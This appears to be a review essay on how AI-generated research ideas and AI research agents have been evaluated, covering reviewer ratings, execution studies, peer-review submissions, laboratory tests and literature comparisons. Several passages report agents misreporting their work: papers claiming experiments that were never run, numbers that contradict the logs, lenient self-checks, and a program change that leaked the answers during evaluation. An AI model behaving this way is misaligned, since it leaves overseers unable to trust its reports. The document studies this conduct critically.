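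GPT-5.1 came first with a rating of 1,294, and GPT-4o, a contemporary of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came 21st with 830. On the standard Elo scale, GPT-5.1 should therefore beat GPT-4o about 94% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-5.1 was well ahead on both feasibility and novelty. The order was the same in small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.1, so the 2024 scores are a poor estimate of what current systems can do.

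The arena included no human proposals, however, so it can't show whether the AI lead over people has grown. Voters also couldn't look anything up, so their novelty votes were first impressions. They agreed with one another 56.8% of the time, about as often as the 2024 reviewers, although the two measures of agreement differ.

Overall quality in the arena correlated most strongly with specificity. The top proposals contained formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while the weakest read like abstracts. This specificity may be a real improvement, since reviewers in 2024 often complained about vagueness. But an LLM can add detail as easily as it writes a rationale, so a specific plan is no longer much evidence that anyone has worked out whether the idea makes sense. Length alone explains little of the preference, since the longer proposal won only 53% to 59% of the time when the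 systems were of similar strength.

The arena also included five agent frameworks, which put an LLM through extra steps such as critique and revision. Four made the model DeepSeek V3.2 perform worse, but the fifth raised it from seventh place to second. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to that framework's repeated reflection on its own drafts.

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, reached the opposite conclusion about reflection. Of the five workflows they compared, reflection scored lowest on novelty, at 2.17 out of 5. Two others, one modelled on Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents debate, and one modelled on Gemini 3 Pro, each scored 4.17. But only six experts took part, giving 30 ratings in total, so each workflow's average comes from six scores. The finding that AI ideas are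 better in some fields than in others is even weaker, because four of the five fields had a single expert. The arena's result deserves much more weight because it is based on hundreds of votes per system.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that experts assessed the output of Google's Co-Scientist on 11 research goals and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They preferred it to the other three AI systems they ranked, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

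### Other fields

In astronomy, *Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* (2026) presents AstroInsight, a system that drafts an idea and refines it repeatedly. Its drafts scored a little over 3 out of 6 for novelty, and on several topics its ideas matched or beat human ones in originality and feasibility. These results agree with those of Si and colleagues on novelty and are somewhat more favourable on feasibility. The evidence from medicine is closer to the 2024 reviewers' comments. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation to Address Challenges in Cardiotoxicity Research*, many of the experiments GPT-4o proposed were too ambitious or lacked practical detail.

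The largest study by far is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses about the question in their own paper, and 6,749 replied. The hypotheses came from 26 LLMs, which were given the question and its background but not the paper's answer. These raters knew the subject better than almost any reviewer could, but they also knew that the hypotheses came from an AI, and they already had their own answer in mind.

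The closer a hypothesis was to an author's own, the more feasible and probable and the less novel she rated it, and the more willing she was to adopt it. Overall, an idea's probability of being true mattered more than twice as much for adoption as its novelty. Si and colleagues' reviewers had rewarded novelty and excitement, but they were scoring other people's projects. A scientist deciding how to spend her next year has more reason to care whether the idea will work.

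Social scientists gave the AI hypotheses the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, so a result from research on prompting may not carry over to fields where researchers disagree about basic theories.

Bao and colleagues also counted how often hypotheses predicted no effect or no difference. Scientists seldom propose such null hypotheses, and each of the 26 LLMs proposed them even less often.

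## What happened when AI proposals were carried out

The reviewers in the 2024 experiment could only guess how each idea would turn out. For their follow-up study, Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out 43 of the same ideas and asked a new group of experts to review the results.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Each researcher named the topics they wanted to work on. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned them an idea on one of those topics, without revealing whether a person or an LLM had written it. Of the 66 people who signed up, 43 finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI one. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, but Si and colleagues stopped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out.

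The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. They spent 103 hours on average. They could change datasets, baselines and other experimental details, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The average scores out of 10, before and after execution, were:

| Criterion | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
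|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, while the AI ideas lost between one and two points on all four criteria. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every criterion (p between 0.001 and 0.025, corrected for testing several criteria).

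The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead over the human ideas, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse. The AI ideas' final scores were lower on every criterion, but when Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the differences was statistically significant. When they counted every review separately, the differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score were significant (p = 0.01), but the difference in novelty was not. The first test is the better guide because reviews of the same project are not independent.

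Some of the fall is probably due to chance. Before execution, the 24 AI ideas had an average score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 experiment. When ratings are this noisy, ideas that scored above average tend to score closer to it when new reviewers rate them. Measured from the 2024 averages, the AI ideas lost about one point more than the human ideas on effectiveness, instead of 1.8, which is still a large difference.

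Neither the AI projects nor the human projects did well in absolute terms, and both groups contained good and bad ones. Among the examples that Si and colleagues picked at random, an AI idea for shortening an LLM's long answers scored 5.0 overall, while a human idea about mathematical reasoning scored 3.0. Scores from before execution did little to predict which projects would succeed, since most correlated only weakly with the later scores. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

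### Why the AI ideas lost more

Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas) and gave both groups' code the same average score. People carrying out AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on them, but they were at least as familiar with their topics as those carrying out human ideas.

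A small part of the fall came from planned human evaluations that were impractical to carry out. In six of the AI proposals, and none of the human ones, the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluations. One proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for native speakers of several languages to rate an LLM's answers, and a reviewer in 2024 thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Leaving out all six projects did not change the main result.

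Si and colleagues think the main reason is that reviewers judged different things before and after execution. With only a proposal to read, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would deserve a place at any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once they had results, reviewers could see that another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", barely improved on asking the LLM to be empathetic. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

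This explains why scores might fall, but not why scores for the human ideas mostly did not, even though reviewers applied the same higher standard to them. Perhaps researchers who have watched similar methods fail tend not to propose them, even if they never write down why. The LLM may have written its fluent rationales without any such experience.

The study was also limited to ideas about prompting and to a 2024 model. Its researchers could not change the method they were given, which made the comparison fair but unlike ordinary research. Li and Chen traced eight real projects and found that a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change in each. In one, researchers wanted an LLM to describe tables after seeing only a few hundred examples. They found that the model quickly learned to copy words from the table but not to write fluently, so they kept the copying mechanism and replaced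 the rest with a pretrained language model. The execution study did not allow such changes, so it tested each method as first proposed.

### Letting a machine run the experiments

At 100 hours per idea, people can test only a few dozen. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests hundreds. LLMs propose changes to a working program and write the code for each one, and the system runs the experiments in parallel and returns the scores. Its two tasks were to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible and to improve the training of a model that solves maths problems.

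The search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round on the first task and 50 on the second. In each round after the first, the LLM wrote some new variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline and some ideas meant to be unlike anything tried so far. The best results were:

| Task | Baseline | AI search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time for the small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
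| Accuracy on maths problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human results came from a public leaderboard for the first task and from students on a Stanford course for the second. The AI's 0.6-point lead on maths should not count for much, because the system chose its best idea by accuracy on the same problems used to report the result, and part of the lead could come from that selection. The 21-point gain over the baseline is far too large to explain that way, but Si and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would carry over to larger models or other datasets.

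Most of the ideas were bad. On the maths task, the ideas that altered the training algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% accuracy, depending on which LLM proposed them, so a typical one did worse than the unchanged program. The winning idea, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was fairly simple. It removed two corrections from the standard training method and tuned the settings, reaching 69.4% early in the search. Sonnet 4.5's results then stopped improving, and GPT-5's also levelled off early. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

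Si and colleagues also trained an LLM on the results through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. The average score rose, but the best score did not. An idea scored zero if its code failed, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The model learned to produce shorter reasoning and ideas that would run. For the first task, the number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start of training to 119 by the end.

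Real experiments therefore helped the system discard bad ideas but did not make it keep looking for unusual ones. During early development, the system's models also changed the program several times in ways that gave the language model being tested access to the words it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this.

### An AI paper passes peer review

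Many research questions have no single score to improve, so developers have also submitted AI-written papers to human reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist produced three submissions for a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that had unexpectedly failed. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned from the start. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

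People did not edit the papers, but at each stage they picked the most promising outputs, checking that the idea fitted the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. Because those others are missing from the count, one success in three is weak evidence of how often the system produces an acceptable paper.

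They also report that newer LLMs write better papers, as rated by an automated reviewer they built. On papers that postdate its training data, this reviewer matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correctly accepting and correctly rejecting papers. But it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. The upward trend may well be real, but acceptance by such a lenient reviewer is poor evidence that any particular paper is sound.

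### Two questions that researchers had already answered

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade its work. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

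The first question was whether researchers can break an LLM's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables has lost accuracy because the data have changed. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits, extra computing for experiments, and internet access. Before the test, the median estimate among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance that the agent would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance.

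The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. They were impressed by the agent's literature reviews, and its early hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. Most of the collaborators had expected it to get stuck on technical errors, but it repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. It went wrong when it drew conclusions from those experiments.

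In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and dismissed all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it stopped looking for a new approach and wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's experience, the particular signals the agent tried do not work, but their failure does not show that other approaches would fail too. The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection.

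In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods over roughly two days. After five hours and some encouraging results from the first, it dropped the other two. It then studied five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", with no principled reason for choosing them. It trained the model on text full of words associated with a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a model could score well by picking up vocabulary. David Africa, an author of the original paper, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

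The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the faults that the human experts later found, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the claims fit the evidence but didn't improve the evidence. For example, if someone objects that five hand-picked traits prove little about personality, a researcher can choose the traits from an established theory and rerun the study, or add a sentence admitting that they were hand-picked. The agents kept choosing something like the second option.

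This differs from presenting a failed study as a success. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or invented results in the final papers. The agents began with attractive claims and gave them up when experiments failed. A subordinate agent misreported something on five occasions, and the main agent caught it each time. Nguyen called one paper's honesty commendable, though Africa found the other so heavily hedged that it was hard to see what the agent had done.

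The agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. But the instructions may have led them to weak conclusions, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose several possible biases. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. One core team member also co-wrote the tables paper. The reviews identified specific faults in the papers, so bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, but two papers are a very small sample.

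The researchers repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the model or the software around it had caused the first run's problems. This agent found a real dataset that had changed over time, an improvement on the mostly artificial data in the first run. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

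### Do newer models do better?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects to drawing broad conclusions from tests like these. It argues that a test run once shows only how certain models performed at the time, and that measuring progress requires repeating the test on later models. The objection is reasonable, especially for the 2024 ideas, and a large benchmark from October 2026 partly answers it.

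For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend their earlier work. The 15 projects covered fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI agents each attempted every project, with no time limit and up to five chances to improve their work. The scientists set the conditions a successful paper had to meet, and the agents saw them in advance.

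None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check for honest reporting. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 it reported work that the agent had not done. A paper failed the check if it failed any single item, so some of these failures may be small, though false claims of completed work are harder to excuse.

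Nine of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 contained such claims, although Kirgis and colleagues found nothing similar in the final papers from the same model. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Kirgis and colleagues told their main agent to double-check the other agents' work. They also studied only two projects, and the two teams were not looking for exactly the same faults.

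Newer models did much better. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the individual honesty items and 60% of the research items. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% and 84%, and 11 of its 15 papers passed the honesty check outright. But GPT-6 Astra also judged every paper, so its lead could partly reflect bias toward its own work. Claude Opus 5.5, which did not judge its own papers, passed 90% and 80%. No agent completed a project to the scientists' standard in the shadow evaluations, but this progress makes those results a poor forecast of what agents will do in a year.

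Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the AI had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but the program checked against the incomplete schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were finished, and later reviews relied on that report without checking the plan.

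Agents that choose their own research questions may choose easy ones. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two recent LLMs review five papers from such agents. Both gave high scores for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and lower scores for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The judges were only LLMs, but they rated the finished AI papers as sound and unsurprising, whereas the human reviewers in 2024 were most impressed by the novelty of AI proposals.

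### Tests in the laboratory

In biology, an experiment can contradict a hypothesis however persuasive an LLM's argument for it is. Google's Co-Scientist system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses against scientific literature and data, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). These checks can reveal contradictions with published work, but determining whether a drug has any effect requires laboratory experiments.

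*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that the system helped identify existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and that tests on cells supported these suggestions. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, two of the three types of drug the system recommended significantly reduced signs of scarring. These results are much stronger evidence than a high rating. However, scientists chose which leukaemia candidates to test, three types of drug are too few to estimate a success rate, and many drugs that work on cells fail in patients.

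The best-known case involves no new experiment. Biologists including José Penadés and Tiago Costa had spent years studying cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside a protein shell, and wanted to know how the same ones got into different species. They had found, but not published, that cf-PICIs attach to the tails of various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the AI's top-ranked hypothesis matched their result. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the system received only the research question, the introduction and the list of references, and that a pending patent had kept the finding secret.

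Critics replied that much of the answer was already in print. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* quotes a New Scientist report that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how cf-PICIs take phage tails, and that the system had been given this paper. At the time, the biologists believed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

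The full mechanism was unpublished, so the AI made a real prediction in Hitchcock and Sober's sense and could not have fitted its hypothesis to the result. But the missing step was fairly short, and the system may have found it by overlooking the restriction that had held the biologists back. The introduction may also have helped, if its writers already knew the answer. Horizons quotes Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, who was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information in this way and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper". Combining scattered findings is useful, and scientists often do it, but one correct answer can't show how often the system does it well.

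### Mathematics and decisive checks

AI systems have done far better in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where they settled several famous open problems in the autumn of 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition has three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. The hypothesis was that for n variables, the worst-case solving time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero.

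On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The "o(n)" in the title means the exponent grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis ruled out.

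A valid proof settled the matter, so nobody had to estimate how exciting or feasible these ideas were. As with any checked proof, the number of earlier failed attempts didn't matter. The problem was also fixed in advance. By contrast, when the agent in the shadow evaluation couldn't build an alarm, it changed its goal to arguing against a whole class of alarms. An AI that can't prove a theorem can also switch to an easier one, but everyone will see that the famous problem is still open.

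A proof checker also gives an AI better feedback while it works. It rejects an invalid step, whatever caveats the AI adds, and shows where the proof failed. The shadow-evaluation agents instead got long reviews in which a fatal flaw appeared alongside complaints about wording, and they had to decide which mattered. Claude Fable 5's faulty list of experiments could mislead the model because the model had written the checking program itself, whereas Lean's rules do not depend on what the AI believes it has finished.

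For the training tasks, timing can show that one program trains a model faster than another, but the AI may find a way to cheat, and the improvement may not work on a larger model. The question about personality traits had no comparable measure. As Kirgis and colleagues argue, an agent can't find the right hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle them, by steadily improving a score.

Better checking probably explains only part of the difference. Anthropic's refutation came from an internal model, while Kirgis and colleagues used models publicly available months earlier. Mathematical questions also need no new data from patients, cells or surveys. Nobody has yet given one system both kinds of problem under equal conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain if empirical research had an equally strict check.

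## Comparing AI ideas with the published literature

Outside mathematics, the published literature is the nearest thing to a fixed standard for judging a new idea. An idea isn't new if an earlier paper contains it, and other researchers probably thought it worth pursuing if a later paper does. Comparing an AI system's ideas with a large collection of papers also shows whether they cover the same range as people's ideas. These comparisons take a lot of reading, which developers increasingly leave to LLM judges.

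### Searching for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 NLP experts to presume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources, whereas the reviewers in the 2024 experiment were not told to look for copying. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' generator, four examples they had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist.

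The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for one that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed source and adjusted the score based on their reply.

After these checks, seven documents scored 5 and five scored 4, together 24% of the total. Six more had unconfirmed scores of 4 or 5, and including them would bring the share to 36%. One of the confirmed copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example from the 2024 experiment. Each part of its method corresponds to a part of a 2023 paper on measuring how uncertain an LLM is, but the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appears in the proposal as a "resonance graph". The reviewers in 2024 had missed the overlap.

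With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The experts may also have been too suspicious, since their task was to find copies. Judging from the published figures, source authors replied in 18 cases, and the score fell to 3 or below in six of them. Some of the unconfirmed accusations would probably have failed too.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then measured how many copies two LLMs caught:

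| What the LLM had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source, side by side | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The copy and a paper search engine | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The copy alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

The LLMs could usually recognise a copy once they had the source, but finding the source was hard. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an AI search tool for academic papers, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. This difficulty helps explain why the generator's own filter, which works like the method in the middle row, discarded only about 1% of proposals. Newer models with better search would probably catch more. But each test copy came from a single paper, and a proposal that mixes three sources should be harder to trace.

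### How much borrowing is normal?

The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that LLMs copy more than people do. Human researchers borrow constantly, and some reinvent an existing method without knowing it.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) gives a rough indication of the human rate, using a dataset built from reviews of ICLR submissions in 2022 and 2023. The dataset includes only ideas whose novelty the reviewers broadly agreed on, 1,381 in all. About 5% fell into the lowest of five bands, for ideas that already exist in full, and another 22% into the next, for minor variations on existing work. These figures are not directly comparable with the 24%, because conference reviewers were not looking for sources and a minor variation that cites its predecessor is not plagiarism. But they suggest that a fair human baseline would be well above zero.

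The count also depends heavily on the cutoff. Only 14% of the AI documents were confirmed direct copies, but the share rises to 68% if "decent similarity" to earlier methods counts. The right cutoff depends on the purpose. A researcher who plans to publish an AI proposal needs to know about every uncredited source, however often human proposals have the same problem. Comparing the novelty of AI and human ideas requires the same experts to search equally hard for the sources of both, without knowing which is which. Nobody has yet done this for the 2024 ideas. Until someone does, the copies are a good reason to distrust high novelty scores on individual AI proposals, but a weaker reason to think that the AI ideas' whole lead in novelty was false.

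### A discovery that was not in the literature

A literature search can't find work that nobody has published. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, which was first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences for 21 hours, and scientists then tested the system in the laboratory. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

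*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022 and had shared their work with Claude while using it. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team had no access to them.

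Both accounts could be true. Both groups had access to the sequences, so two searches for unusual repeats could easily have found the same pattern. If they did, the match is some evidence that the pattern is worth studying. The disagreement matters more for the claim about autonomy. In the dispute over Google's Co-Scientist, critics could point to a published paper that the system had received. In this case, an outsider would need the agents' full instructions and logs to see how much the scientists had narrowed the search.

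### Where AI ideas cluster

An AI system could produce ideas that are all new and still keep making the same kind of suggestion. To test for this, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tried to put LLMs in the position of researchers who were about to have an idea:

1. They took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*.
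2. An LLM extracted each paper's central idea and rewrote it as a motivation and a method.
3. Working from that idea and the paper's section on related work, the LLM picked out four to eight earlier studies that had probably led to it.
4. Nine LLMs received the titles and abstracts of those studies, but not the paper itself, and each proposed a new idea.
5. Another LLM sorted every idea, human or AI, into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method.

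The LLMs' ideas connected or combined existing work much more often than the human ideas did. Between 47% and 64% of the LLMs' ideas, depending on the model, started from the claim that two lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23% and 39% proposed combining or unifying existing methods, compared with 5% of the human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, the main verb was "integrate" in 34% of AI ideas and 2% of human ideas. Human ideas were about ten times as likely to "replace" something, such as one faulty component of a method.

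When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was allowed to reason for longer, its share of bridging ideas rose from 50% to 71%. Providing summaries of the full papers didn't reduce the tendency towards bridging either. Vagueness doesn't fully explain this tendency, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favoured bridging ideas even though its ideas were slightly more specific than the human ones.

The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. Anyone given six abstracts and asked to find gaps across them will be tempted to connect them. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and got the same preference, but every version supplied a set of papers. The human ideas also came from finished articles, whose authors had seen their results before they wrote the motivation. Some projects that began as attempts to combine two methods may have been presented in print as fixing a specific fault. Even so, a fourfold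 or fivefold difference is too large for the set-up alone to explain.

The preference for ideas that connect separate literatures matters when judging a proposal's rationale. One can nearly always find two literatures that nobody has connected, so almost any proposal can be justified this way, and the justification is little evidence that the connection is worth making.

Some of the narrowness of AI-generated ideas comes from the papers the model is given. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 ideas with ten models. When a model wrote ideas from the same eight papers, they were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas it wrote from the topic alone. Giving the model different sets of papers made the pooled ideas 10% to 18% more varied under four of the five methods of choosing the papers.

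Wang and colleagues also removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the text of its idea changed. In 79% of cases, the same one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts of the idea, from motivation to validation plan. The paper at the top of the list received 22% to 35% of the measured influence, even when the researchers shuffled the list. An equal share would be 12.5%. A researcher who wants a wider range of ideas will therefore gain much more from changing the papers than from asking again with the same ones.

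### Matching papers that came later

Jiang's *HindSight* tests ideas by their later success. The method splits time at June 2023. One version of a generator could search papers from before that date, while the other received only the name of a topic. Each wrote 100 ideas about AI. A program then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and counted a match when the texts were similar enough. Every paper had an impact score,

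h = 0.6c + 0.4v,

where c is its citation count, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea received the highest h among its matches, or zero if it had none.

Of the ideas written with access to the literature, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of those written without it. The average scores were 0.30 and 0.12. An LLM judge, however, gave the two groups almost identical overall scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the ideas written without the literature as more novel. It gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, which was too broad to match any later paper.

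The 81% is not a reliable measure of foresight, because the model may have seen some of the papers it appeared to predict. Both versions used Llama 3.3, whose training data run to December 2023, six months after the split. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before the split to provide one. Jiang's main example of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a much-cited method for controlling image generators, which came out during those six months, in August 2023.

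The impact scores also mean less than they seem to. The median for ideas written with the literature was 0.403, almost exactly the score that matching a top-conference paper with hardly any citations would give. These ideas matched nine papers on average and only the best match counted, so proposing something in a crowded area may be enough to score well. Jiang included no human ideas for comparison, and they might have done as well or better. The comparison between the two generators is more useful, because the training-data problem affects both equally and the results reveal something the LLM judge did not detect.

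### Can an LLM judge novelty?

*HindSight* used one judge, but several benchmarks have since tested LLM judges more directly. In Schopf and Färber's RINoBench, a model reads an idea and the abstracts of about 25 related papers, then assigns a novelty score from 1 to 5 and explains it. The explanations from GPT-5, the best of seven models, mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points on what was already known and 86% of their points on what was new. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's points had no basis in the material.

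Schopf and Färber measured the accuracy of the models' novelty scores with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each of the five possible scores equal weight. GPT-5 got 17.2, while picking scores at random would be expected to get about 18. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for a judge that always answered 3. None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest band. They mostly gave 3s and 4s, and rated every idea as at least somewhat new.

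The benchmark is somewhat unfair to the models. The reviewers had read the full papers and scored them partly on the novelty of the results, which the models weren't given. An LLM also combined the reviewers' comments into the reference explanations, and another LLM graded how well the models' explanations matched them, so the agreement may look better than it is. These problems could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain scores this poor.

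*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested something simpler, the research question. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. LLMs read the papers behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two human experts and two LLM judges compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the one the human researchers had pursued, and chose the less obvious. The experts did not know which question was GPT-5.5's.

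| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

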